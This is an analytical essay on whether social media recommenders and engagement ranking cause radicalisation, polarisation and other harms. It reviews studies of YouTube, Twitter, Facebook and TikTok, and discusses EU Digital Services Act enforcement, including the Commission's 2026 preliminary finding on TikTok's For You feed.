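*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes an "amplification paradox", in which audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme content, yet real users rarely watch it unless it already suits their tastes. An audit account that clicks on whatever comes up therefore shows what a platform makes available but overstates how much extreme content most people see.

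People do move between these channels. Ribeiro and colleagues followed commenters from year to year. Among those they could still track who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, about 12% commented on an alt-right video in 2018, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on mainstream media channels. The commenters seem to have been sympathetic, since only five of the 900 comments the team checked were critical of the video. But the researchers say their work offers little insight into why people moved.

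The browsing panel, which groups many of the milder channels together as "anti-woke", produced different results. In an average month, 2% of people who mainly watched anti-woke channels switched to mainly far-right ones, while 6% of far-right viewers went the other way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the milder channels were not a gateway. These rates don't settle the question, however, because the anti-woke audience grew much faster than the far-right one. Once it was more than three times as large, a 2% rate would have moved more people towards the far right than a 6% rate moved away.

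### Do the videos change beliefs?

Many viewers of extremist YouTube channels held hostile views before researchers began tracking their viewing. Chen's team had survey answers from 2018 for most participants, including whether they agreed that women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. The team's model predicts that someone with the lowest score for hostility to women would watch five seconds of extremist videos a week in 2020, and someone with the highest score would watch 51 minutes. The survey shows only that the hostility came before the viewing in the study, because YouTube may have helped create it before 2018.

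Liu and colleagues tested the effect on beliefs directly, in four experiments with 8,883 people. For the first three, they built a copy of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. A random half of the participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, and the rest got three.

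The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. For example, liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points as a share of what conservatives watched. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the clearest effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in one of the two minimum-wage experiments.

The fourth experiment simulated a rabbit hole by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasing extremity made no measurable difference, but moderates moved slightly towards whichever side they were shown, which suggests that the experiment could detect persuasion.

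This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary viewers radicalise in an evening, but the participants watched for only about 23 minutes on average. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and a video about wages gives viewers no reason to hate other people. They say they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. That group matters because a platform could do great harm by radicalising one user in 10,000, as the base-rate example shows.

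### From belief to violence

None of these YouTube studies covers the fourth link. The best summary of the evidence on that link is the 2022 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, which combined 53 studies of radicalisation and all kinds of media. The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Media use | Radical beliefs | Radical violence |
|---|---|---|
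| Watching television | 0.01 | No estimate |
| Passive exposure to radical material online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure, such as interacting with it | 0.22 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. The review finds that, compared with risk factors unrelated to media, online exposure is a relatively small factor for radical beliefs but a relatively large one for violence.

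That ranking seems to support governments' concern about the internet, but it does not show whether the online activity or the radicalisation came first. Someone who has already joined a violent group will watch its videos and talk to its members online, and someone planning an attack may search for instructions. Age, sex and poor self-control could also explain part of the relationship, if impulsive young men are more likely both to watch such material and to be violent. The reviewers rate most of the studies as low quality.

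Only four of the 53 studies were experiments. On average, a single exposure to material that researchers expected to radicalise people increased radical beliefs by 0.08 standard deviations, and the true effect could be zero. Among people with aggressive personalities, the increase was 0.13. A single video therefore seems to have little effect, which agrees with Liu's results. Repeated exposure might have more, but it would be unethical to test this by showing people terrorist propaganda for a year.

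### Short-video feeds

The YouTube evidence may not apply to TikTok or YouTube Shorts. On ordinary YouTube, a viewer has to choose a recommended video or leave autoplay on. In a short-video feed, every item is a recommendation, and the user sees at least the start of it before swiping away. Users are therefore much more likely to watch what is recommended, which is the second link in the chain, and the software uses how long they watch to choose what to show next.

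Audits of short-video feeds disagree about what the feeds go on to recommend. Pecher and colleagues found that cooking videos displaced every divisive topic except politics in their test accounts' feeds. They also summarise several other audits. A large audit of YouTube Shorts began with videos about Taiwan's presidential election and the South China Sea, and found that recommendations quickly turned to entertainment. One audit of TikTok found that the app favoured right-leaning videos for new users and then gave established users more of whatever they already agreed with. Another found that it drew users towards far-right content they had not looked for.

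The findings about boys are more worrying. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) describes audits in which researchers posed as boys and young men and encountered the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist influencers and forums. In an Australian audit of YouTube and YouTube Shorts, accounts that liked and followed such influencers received progressively more radical videos. This is close to the first link of the rabbit hole claim, but the accounts had shown clear interest in the material. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real TikTok users' data, which found that 30% to 50% of the videos shown were personalised and that likes and follows had the most influence.

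Studies that use test accounts cannot show whether short videos change people's beliefs, and nobody has published a study of short videos that combines real users' feeds with earlier measures of their attitudes, as Chen's did for YouTube. Research on young people is thin in general, and *PROTOCOL*, a 2025 plan for a review of radicalisation among schoolchildren, calls the field "nascent". The European Commission has nevertheless reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over rabbit holes.

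### YouTube as a library

Hosseinmardi's browsing study suggests instead that people use YouTube more like a library: they learn about a video from a website, a podcast or a friend, then come to YouTube to watch it. Viewers of far-right channels were three times as likely as the average user to also visit far-right websites. Extremist books have also played a part in some people's radicalisation, including that of the Oklahoma City bombers, without any software recommending them.

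A platform can do harm by hosting extremist videos even when it doesn't recommend them. Of the 290 extremist channels on Chen's list, 213 were still on YouTube in January 2021. Hosting let their owners build an audience and, in some cases, earn a share of the advertising revenue. It also let people on other sites link to their videos. Visits to fringe networks such as Gab and 4chan preceded 9% of views of extremist videos, a large share for such small sites.

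A channel's content can also change. Ribeiro and colleagues mention The Golden One, an alt-right channel that began with videos about bodybuilding and computer games. A teenager who subscribed for the bodybuilding videos would later have received political ones without following any recommendation to a new channel. Chen's definition of a rabbit hole would exclude his case, as would most audits.

If the rabbit hole account is right, the remedy is to change the recommender. A platform could stop recommending borderline videos to people who have shown no interest in them, as YouTube says it has done. This would not require deleting lawful speech, and regulators could check the results with test accounts. But a better feed may not change people's views. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news but had no detectable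 effect on their attitudes.

The library account suggests concentrating on the channels and their committed audiences. A platform could remove the worst channels, stop paying them, or refuse to recommend them even to subscribers, who received 45% of the recommendations for extremist channels in Chen's data. Removal is the bluntest of these measures, but much extremist material is lawful. Removal may also just move people elsewhere, as happened when Parler went offline. Platforms would do better to act together, as they already do against terrorist propaganda.

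The evidence on YouTube since 2019 favours the library account, in which users seek out extremist material themselves. Browsing data from earlier years also support this account, but they cannot show what YouTube recommended. Which account fits short-video feeds is still unknown. Both can be true of the same person, who might discover a channel through a recommendation and then look for similar material himself.

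Neither set of remedies would affect the private group that Martin joined. The German and Russian hate crime studies suggest that platforms add to violence mainly by helping people organise. If so, a regulator who looked only at recommended videos would miss the stage at which an attack becomes likely.

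## Do the harms share a cause? Ranking, advertising and market concentration

Many critics of platforms see the six harms as symptoms of one business model. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advertisers pay platforms for users' attention.
2. Platforms therefore rank posts by predicted engagement.
3. This ranking favours posts that provoke people or keep them scrolling compulsively.
4. Those posts feed each of the six harms.

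The first two steps are broadly right, but companies without advertisers also want people to keep using their products. Netflix played the next episode automatically for years before it sold any adverts, because subscribers who stop watching tend to cancel. Many video games that players struggle to stop playing make their money from in-game purchases.

The last two steps are harder to establish, and depend partly on how a company defines engagement.

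### The ranking formula

In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula for calculating engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The software estimates the probability that a user will take each of several actions, such as liking a tweet or replying to it. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

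score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of an action and *w* is the value the company puts on it.

The weights the company chooses can determine the order of the feed. Suppose the software has two posts to show Martin, the invented viewer of videos about migrants. One is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and the other is a complaint about the hostel.

| | Puppy photograph | Complaint about the hostel |
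|---|---|---|
| Chance that Martin likes it | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that he comments | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a comment is worth 2 likes | 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22 | 0.05 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.11 |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 likes | 0.20 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.95 |

The puppy post ranks first when a comment is worth less than 7.5 likes and the complaint ranks first when it is worth more, although Martin and the posts are the same in both cases. This simple formula also counts an insulting comment the same as a congratulatory one.

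### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018, when it redesigned its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal company documents to describe the results. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and that he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. According to the documents, the company also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that users might eventually leave.

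Facebook measured its success with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that the company had already begun to count reactions, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. By September 2020 a reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

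In the company's tests, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. The head of BuzzFeed complained that a list mocking white people had attracted 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

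Both had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, and a party that insults its opponents has an interest in attributing the insults to an algorithm. Facebook's own tests are better evidence because they compared two versions of the ranking. The new system promoted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or reshare. When the company reduced this boost for posts about politics and health, less false content spread, and it adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if that reduced engagement. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large the effect on false content was.

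A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions in America had been growing since long before the company existed. This is true, but the 2018 change could still have made them worse.

The episode also weakens the case for a single cause. If one cause explained most of each harm, the harms should usually rise and fall together, but people spent less time on Facebook while, by these accounts, its politics became angrier. Ranking by viewing time and ranking by comments are both engagement ranking, but the first seems more likely to encourage compulsive watching and the second to encourage arguments. The chronological feed that researchers tested on Facebook in 2020 reduced incivility and time spent but increased content from untrustworthy sources.

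### Does engagement ranking favour hostile posts?

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents tend to get more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but it could not isolate the algorithms' effect. People may simply follow accounts that post such things.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

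The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological ones. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the ranked feed, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

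This is the best evidence for the third step of the argument, at least for provocation. It is less relevant to the fourth, because users reported how they felt just after reading a tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But the comparison may understate the algorithm's influence. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm ranks them higher, the chronological feed will contain those tweets too.

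More recent evidence suggests that replies may be part of the explanation. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American X users, collected in autumn 2024. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote those that matched users' values less well (correlation −0.15).

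People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, while their replies matched their values much less closely. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The software could therefore treat a reply arguing with a post as a sign of interest in it, as in the hostel example. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation causally. They recorded only 961 acts of engagement with labelled posts, from 149 people, and the published weights were more than a year old by then.

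### What platforms lose by hiding toxic posts

If provocative posts hold people's attention, hiding them should reduce use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), using a browser extension on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group of the 742 participants. It hid the roughly 7% of posts, comments and replies that software predicted at least three in ten people would find toxic.

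People in that group spent 9% less time on Facebook than the control group. They saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension did not act on their own posts.

So companies have a financial reason to tolerate some abuse, but it seems modest. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, and the researchers put the lost advertising revenue at about $440 across all participants. Milli and colleagues point out that moving hostile political posts down X's feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. How much a company loses from a calmer feed may therefore depend on whether it hides hostile posts or just ranks them lower. It may also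 depend on the platform, since use of X did not fall in the trial by Stray and colleagues.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, which helps explain why toxic posts attract users. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. Yet people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts in future than similar neutral ones. Swearing without hatred had no such effect, and people found it more entertaining than the clean version. Clicking is therefore a poor measure of enjoyment, as the ratings of political tweets also suggest.

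This is good evidence that toxic posts increase engagement, but not that ranking promotes them, because a company that sells attention would also benefit from such posts in a chronological feed.

### Similar faults without ranking

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple social network with 500 artificial users. A language model controlled each user, with a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost and follow each other. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follows were between users in the same political camp. A tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers.

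Larooij and Törnberg's claim that these faults appeared without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right, because half of each timeline came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts. A chronological version of the network removed this bias and is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But political segregation did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. None of the five other changes they tested solved all three problems. Giving priority to posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced segregation most, but about 87% of follows were still within one political camp.

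Their explanation is that people repost what moves them, and others find accounts to follow through those reposts, so emotional sharing shapes the network even without a ranked feed. This is plausible, but the artificial users may have behaved more like stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans than like real people. The correlation between partisanship and followers was also weak, at 0.11. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which Meta staff co-wrote, gives some reason to trust such simulations. Its artificial users responded to extra news in the same direction as people in a comparable experiment, but predicting that response is easier than predicting how a whole network will develop.

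Some of these harms have also occurred among real people without a ranked feed. Facebook opened to most of the American colleges in the mental health study in 2004 and 2005, but didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006. The decline in students' mental health therefore can't have started with a ranked feed, and comparing oneself with other people is a likelier cause. Twitter had no ranked feed until 2016, so the well-known finding that false stories spread faster there than true ones is based mostly on years when users spread them by retweeting. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread in India through WhatsApp, a messaging service that shows messages in the order they arrive, and mobs killed more than 20 people.

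*The Drivers of Platform Harm*, a research review from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists different drivers for different problems. Engagement algorithms are one of the five it lists for radicalisation and incitement. Its list for networked harassment includes anonymity, the ease with which banned users open new accounts, and the high volume of posts, but nothing related to ranking. Much of the underlying research is correlational, so it doesn't establish how much each driver matters.

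These cases show that the harms can arise without engagement ranking, but ranking could still make them worse. In his guide to recommender systems for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan thinks problems such as Twitter's negativity emerge from users and the algorithm together, rather than from either alone, because users adapt to what the software rewards and the software learns from users. This is probably right, but it makes it very hard to measure how much ranking contributes.

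### What users want

Some of the hostility is there because people like it. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated and selected ten for a feed based on what that person wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feeds.

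A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore be both more pleasant and more of an echo chamber. This result is tentative, because the software had only 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from political opponents if there were any. When Milli's team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

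User demand also explains much of the audience for extremist videos on YouTube. It explains political anger on Twitter less well, since people said they wanted less of it than they got.

### Data collection and market power

Some critics trace these harms to a common cause in the data that companies collect. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that Google, and later Facebook, gathered far more data on people's behaviour than their services needed, and used it to sell advertisers predictions of what people would do. She thinks these firms have a growing incentive to manipulate their users, because behaviour is easier to predict when a company can steer it.

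The writer Cory Doctorow replies in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk too seriously. He thinks they are good at finding people who already want something and much worse at changing anyone's mind. The experiments with political adverts and slanted YouTube recommendations mostly support him, since neither changed people's attitudes much.

The legal scholar Julie Cohen (2023), in *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, is more specific about how the data affect what people see. She describes three connected systems. Ranking software orders the feed. Ready-made code that platforms give to app developers sends back information about what people do in other apps. Advertisers use a dashboard to choose their audience, and Meta's version also lets them upload many variants of an advert and finds out which gets the most response from which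 people. Propagandists can exploit the same tools that ordinary businesses use.

This helps to explain how someone with money and a false story can find the people most likely to believe it, which a theory about ranking alone does not explain. But Cohen describes how the system can spread harm without measuring how much harm it spreads. A feed can also rank by engagement without data from other apps. TikTok, for example, learns a great deal just from how long people watch. Cohen also acknowledges an objection from the lawyer Daphne Keller, who takes such arguments seriously but fears that regulating the business model would gradually lead to censorship.

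Cohen also thinks that American scholars of free speech pay too much attention to who owns platforms and how dominant they are. Doctorow, by contrast, considers monopoly the main problem. Those who blame market power argue that a dominant company can neglect unhappy users because they have nowhere else to go. The American students who stayed on TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave are evidence for part of this argument, although they stayed more because their friends were there than because they lacked rival apps.

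More competition might not make feeds calmer, since competition from TikTok pushed Instagram towards a more algorithmic feed. The participants who no longer saw toxic posts spent more time on other sites, so a company that removes such posts may lose users to rivals that don't. Market power seems to explain why people stay on a platform better than it explains what the platform shows them. It also increases the damage from a bad decision, since Facebook's new ranking weights in 2018 affected more than two billion people.

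### How well the shared cause fits each harm

Engagement ranking probably contributes to several of the harms, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause of any of them. The strongest evidence is that it shows people angrier and more partisan posts. Evidence on how those posts affect people is much weaker. The ratings below measure how well the evidence supports ranking as a cause of each harm, not how serious the harm is.

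| Harm | Evidence for engagement ranking as a cause | Evidence for other causes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Less false content spread when Facebook reduced its boost for reshares | False stories spread fast on Twitter before it ranked feeds; Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 had less untrustworthy content than a chronological one | Mixed |
| Hate speech | Toxic posts increase engagement and advert views | Anonymity and weak moderation; groups that organise attacks in private | Moderate for exposure, weak for violence |
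| Echo chambers | Facebook's ranking increased segregation in posts from friends and pages | People follow others like themselves, as simulated users did even with chronological recommendations | Weak |
| Polarisation | Twitter's ranking promoted hostile posts, and moving such posts down X's feed slightly reduced dislike | American polarisation was rising long before social media | Moderate, for a small effect |
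| Digital addiction | People spend more time on ranked feeds | Habit, friends' presence and features such as autoplay, including on services without adverts | Moderate for time spent, untested for addiction |
| Radicalisation | Some audits of short-video feeds found increasingly extreme recommendations | Viewers of extremist YouTube channels mostly subscribe to them or arrive from elsewhere | Weak for YouTube, unknown for short videos |

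## What is missed when harms are handled one by one

If engagement ranking caused a tenth of each of the six harms (an invented figure), a regulator who studied the harms separately would find each time that most of the harm had other causes, and might never address ranking. Critics of harm-by-harm regulation worry about this kind of oversight. The European Commission's latest case against TikTok, which concerns its recommender system, is a good test of whether they are right.

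### The business model as a given

The Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to identify and reduce the risks its own service creates. The accounting scholar Michael Power argues that such rules copy the way companies manage threats to their own profits. Staff work on well-defined problems, keep records for an auditor, and treat the company's commercial aims as fixed.

Handling harms one by one separates problems from one another and keeps some questions off the agenda, a result that scholars of risk regulation call boundary reinforcement. A platform can truthfully report on its hate speech filter and its screen-time reminders without discussing whether it should be selling attention, just as an oil company can report lower emissions from its drilling without discussing whether it should be selling oil.

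*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared what TikTok and Meta told European regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits. TikTok lists its screen-time tools among its protections for young users in the EU. According to the documents, its managers approved such tools on condition that they reduced use by no more than 5%. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on the app, and a 5% cut from four hours is 12 minutes. One employee pointed out that these users saw adverts, so the tools might cost the company money.

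Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' case, some are several years old, and the companies say they have not had a full chance to respond. Still, TikTok accepted only a small reduction in the risk, and this cap on how well a safety measure could work is a clear example of what Power describes.

However, a regulator does not have to accept the company's cap. The Act allows the Commission to reject ineffective measures, and the possible measures include changes to the recommender system. Safety law also often leaves business models alone. Factory inspectors could insist on guards for the machines without asking whether a mill should make its money from cotton. The comparison works less well for a platform, because the time people spend watching is both what it sells and, for some users, the harm. But the objection depends on the evidence that the business model causes the harms,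 and that evidence is mixed.

### Judging each company alone

Nobody has to assess what happens when all the large platforms behave alike. Most of them ban sexually explicit or suggestive posts, and any one of them can defend the ban as protecting children. A sex educator who loses her account on one platform can move to another, unless every large platform has the same rule. In that case she has no large audience anywhere, and no company will record the loss in its risk report because each describes only its own service.

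The same reasoning applies to advertising. One network that relies on personalised adverts may do little damage to the variety of the media if its rivals earn their money in other ways, but the damage may be greater when almost all networks depend on the same source of income.

False stories that move between sites raise a similar problem. *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, by Jóźwiak, describes a March 2025 workshop where researchers and campaigners could not tell whether the law required companies to look at risks across platforms. None of the companies had done so in their first reports, although an independent study of Russian disinformation for the Commission suggested that they should.

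Judging companies one at a time makes practical sense because a legal duty has to apply to someone in particular, and it would be unfair to fine Instagram for a result that depended on TikTok's rules. Asking the companies to coordinate could also make things worse. If they agreed on a common nudity policy, the sex educator would have even fewer places to post.

A regulator is better suited to the job. The European Board for Digital Services collects the companies' findings every year and could look for effects that no single company would see. So far it has mostly compiled what it received, a criticism Watolla makes of its first report.

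### Remedies that get in each other's way

Removing posts to protect a group can silence members of the same group, because software misreads the way they write. Reporting on each risk separately makes this easy to overlook, partly because averages conceal it. Suppose a minority writes 5% of a platform's harmless posts. A filter wrongly removes 3% of the minority's harmless posts and 1% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is

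0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.1%.

A company that published only the 1.1% error rate would appear to treat everyone well, even though one group was losing posts at three times the rate of the rest. An error rate also doesn't measure how much each mistake harms the person affected. Losing an account for a week is a nuisance for most people, but someone who sells through it loses a week's income.

The existing law can deal with part of this. Companies must consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, and a regulator could ask them for error rates by language or dialect. But even with better figures, someone must still judge how many wrongful removals are acceptable for one fewer threat. A measure that makes political falsehoods harder to find may also make small independent news sites harder to find. People with different politics will disagree about whether that is acceptable, so it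 is not a technical question, even when it is described as one of "risk".

### What should a platform aim for?

The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the usual approach to online harms a "Whac-A-Mole" strategy, in which governments leave platforms' basic purpose as it is and add a countermeasure for each fault they identify in online communication. Lazar accepts that this work is important but thinks it also needs a positive aim.

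He gives several reasons. The faults may be regular side effects of the pursuit of profit, in which case a company will produce new ones while it repairs the old. When countermeasures conflict, people need a shared aim to weigh them against each other. An aim also limits the means, since it helps show who may use power over public debate and how. Most practically, a regulator who tells a platform to stop ranking by engagement needs some idea of what the platform should rank by instead.

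Lazar also groups the faults differently, into abuse, epistemic pollution and manipulation. Abuse covers communication that harms or silences people. Epistemic pollution makes it harder for people to form accurate beliefs. Manipulation influences people's decisions in ways that compromise their ability to decide for themselves.

Hate speech falls mainly under abuse, and misinformation falls mainly under epistemic pollution. Lazar counts radicalisation, affective polarisation and widespread anxiety about body image as manipulation, even where nobody intended it. Echo chambers would fit most naturally under epistemic pollution, and compulsive use under manipulation. A single post can belong to all three categories.

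This grouping is tidier than the British government's 2019 list because it sorts harms by what they do to people. But its three headings can hide as many differences as a list of six. Manipulation, for example, includes both a recruiter who grooms one teenager and a feed that leaves millions of voters disliking each other slightly more. A police officer might stop the recruiter but couldn't do anything about the feed.

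Lazar calls his positive aim communicative justice. Freedom of expression, as people usually understand it, protects speakers from interference. It gives little guidance to a company deciding which of ten thousand lawful posts to show first, since a post can stay online without interference and still reach no one. Communicative justice is meant to guide that decision. It concerns what a healthy public sphere should achieve, what procedures should govern it, and who has the authority to run it.

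People disagree about what a healthy public sphere is like. Some want calmer arguments, while others think calls for calm have always helped those in power. A government that imposed its own answer would come close to choosing which opinions people hear, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably stop it. Lazar sensibly leaves open whether platforms should have the final authority, but regulators have to act while philosophers still disagree.

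A more modest aim would be to give users more of what they say they want. The Commission has now asked TikTok for something like this.

### TikTok and the fifth dieting video

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaks the Digital Services Act. It explained in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026) that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. This can harm users' mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission criticised both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its response to it.

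The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video is harmless to most people, but officials were worried about users who see hundreds or thousands of them.

TikTok had recognised the problem of repetitive content, which it calls "concentrated content". But its 2025 risk report gave a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also covers extended use, dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok rated the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after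 them. A reader cannot tell how much of either overall rating is due to repetition.

TikTok supported the lower rating with figures for videos it had removed after users reported them. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola points out that these figures cannot show whether the safeguard against repetition works, because that safeguard applies to videos TikTok permits. In an invented example, Lena, who is 15, watches 200 videos a day under one of two versions of the feed.

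| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Videos Lena watches | 200 | 200 |
| Permitted videos about dieting | 10 | 120 |
| Share about dieting | 5% | 60% |
| Rule-breaking videos removed before she sees them | 2 | 2 |

The removal figures are identical for both versions, although only version B is a rabbit hole. A useful report would show how many similar videos a user like Lena gets after watching a few, and how much TikTok's safeguard reduces that number. TikTok's report does not even include how much repetition the company tolerates.

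TikTok may well have had the data for the comparison that the risk report lacked, between people who have a feature and people who don't. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have made a difference to him.

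The Commission says it obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. It concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

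For example, suppose the software predicts that Lena will watch a dieting video for 40 seconds and a comedy clip for 15, and ranks them by those numbers. She presses "not interested", and the software takes 20 points off dieting videos. Their score drops to 20, which is still more than the comedy clip's 15, so she keeps seeing dieting videos first.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distort how its platform works and that its users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Part of this dispute should be easy to settle, since anyone can press the button on a test account and count the videos that follow. However, outsiders cannot check the Commission's results, because it keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

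Two independent audits had different results, and neither measured anyone's health. Lisa Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) cites research by Amnesty International in which a child's test account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, test accounts watched both cooking videos and videos on divisive subjects, and the cooking videos crowded out most of the divisive subjects. The results may differ because the subjects were different, or because the accounts in the second audit also showed an interest in cooking.

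### Does the case reach the business model?

A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. The changes the Commission wants give this description some support. TikTok would rely more on preferences users state explicitly, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

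An investigation that began with well-being has therefore led officials to the main signal in the ranking system. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), written after the earlier case on addictive design, argues that the law was always meant to work like this, because it covers risks from a service's design as well as illegal posts. This is a serious answer to the complaint that separate categories reinforce the boundaries between harms. The well-being category did not stop officials from asking how the feed works, and it may have helped by giving them a specific harm to look for.

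The answer is incomplete because TikTok would still earn its money from adverts and so would still want people to keep watching. The case also rests on mental health, so the Commission need not examine how the same change would affect false stories or political hostility, even though a feed that ignored viewing time would change what people saw on every subject.

The Commission is also still proceeding one company at a time. It is investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram separately, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The proposed KIDS Act would forbid all platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule, which suggests that a narrow case can lead to a general rule. But because the rule would ban only sole reliance on engagement,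 a platform that gave viewing time 95% of the weight and a user survey 5% might comply.

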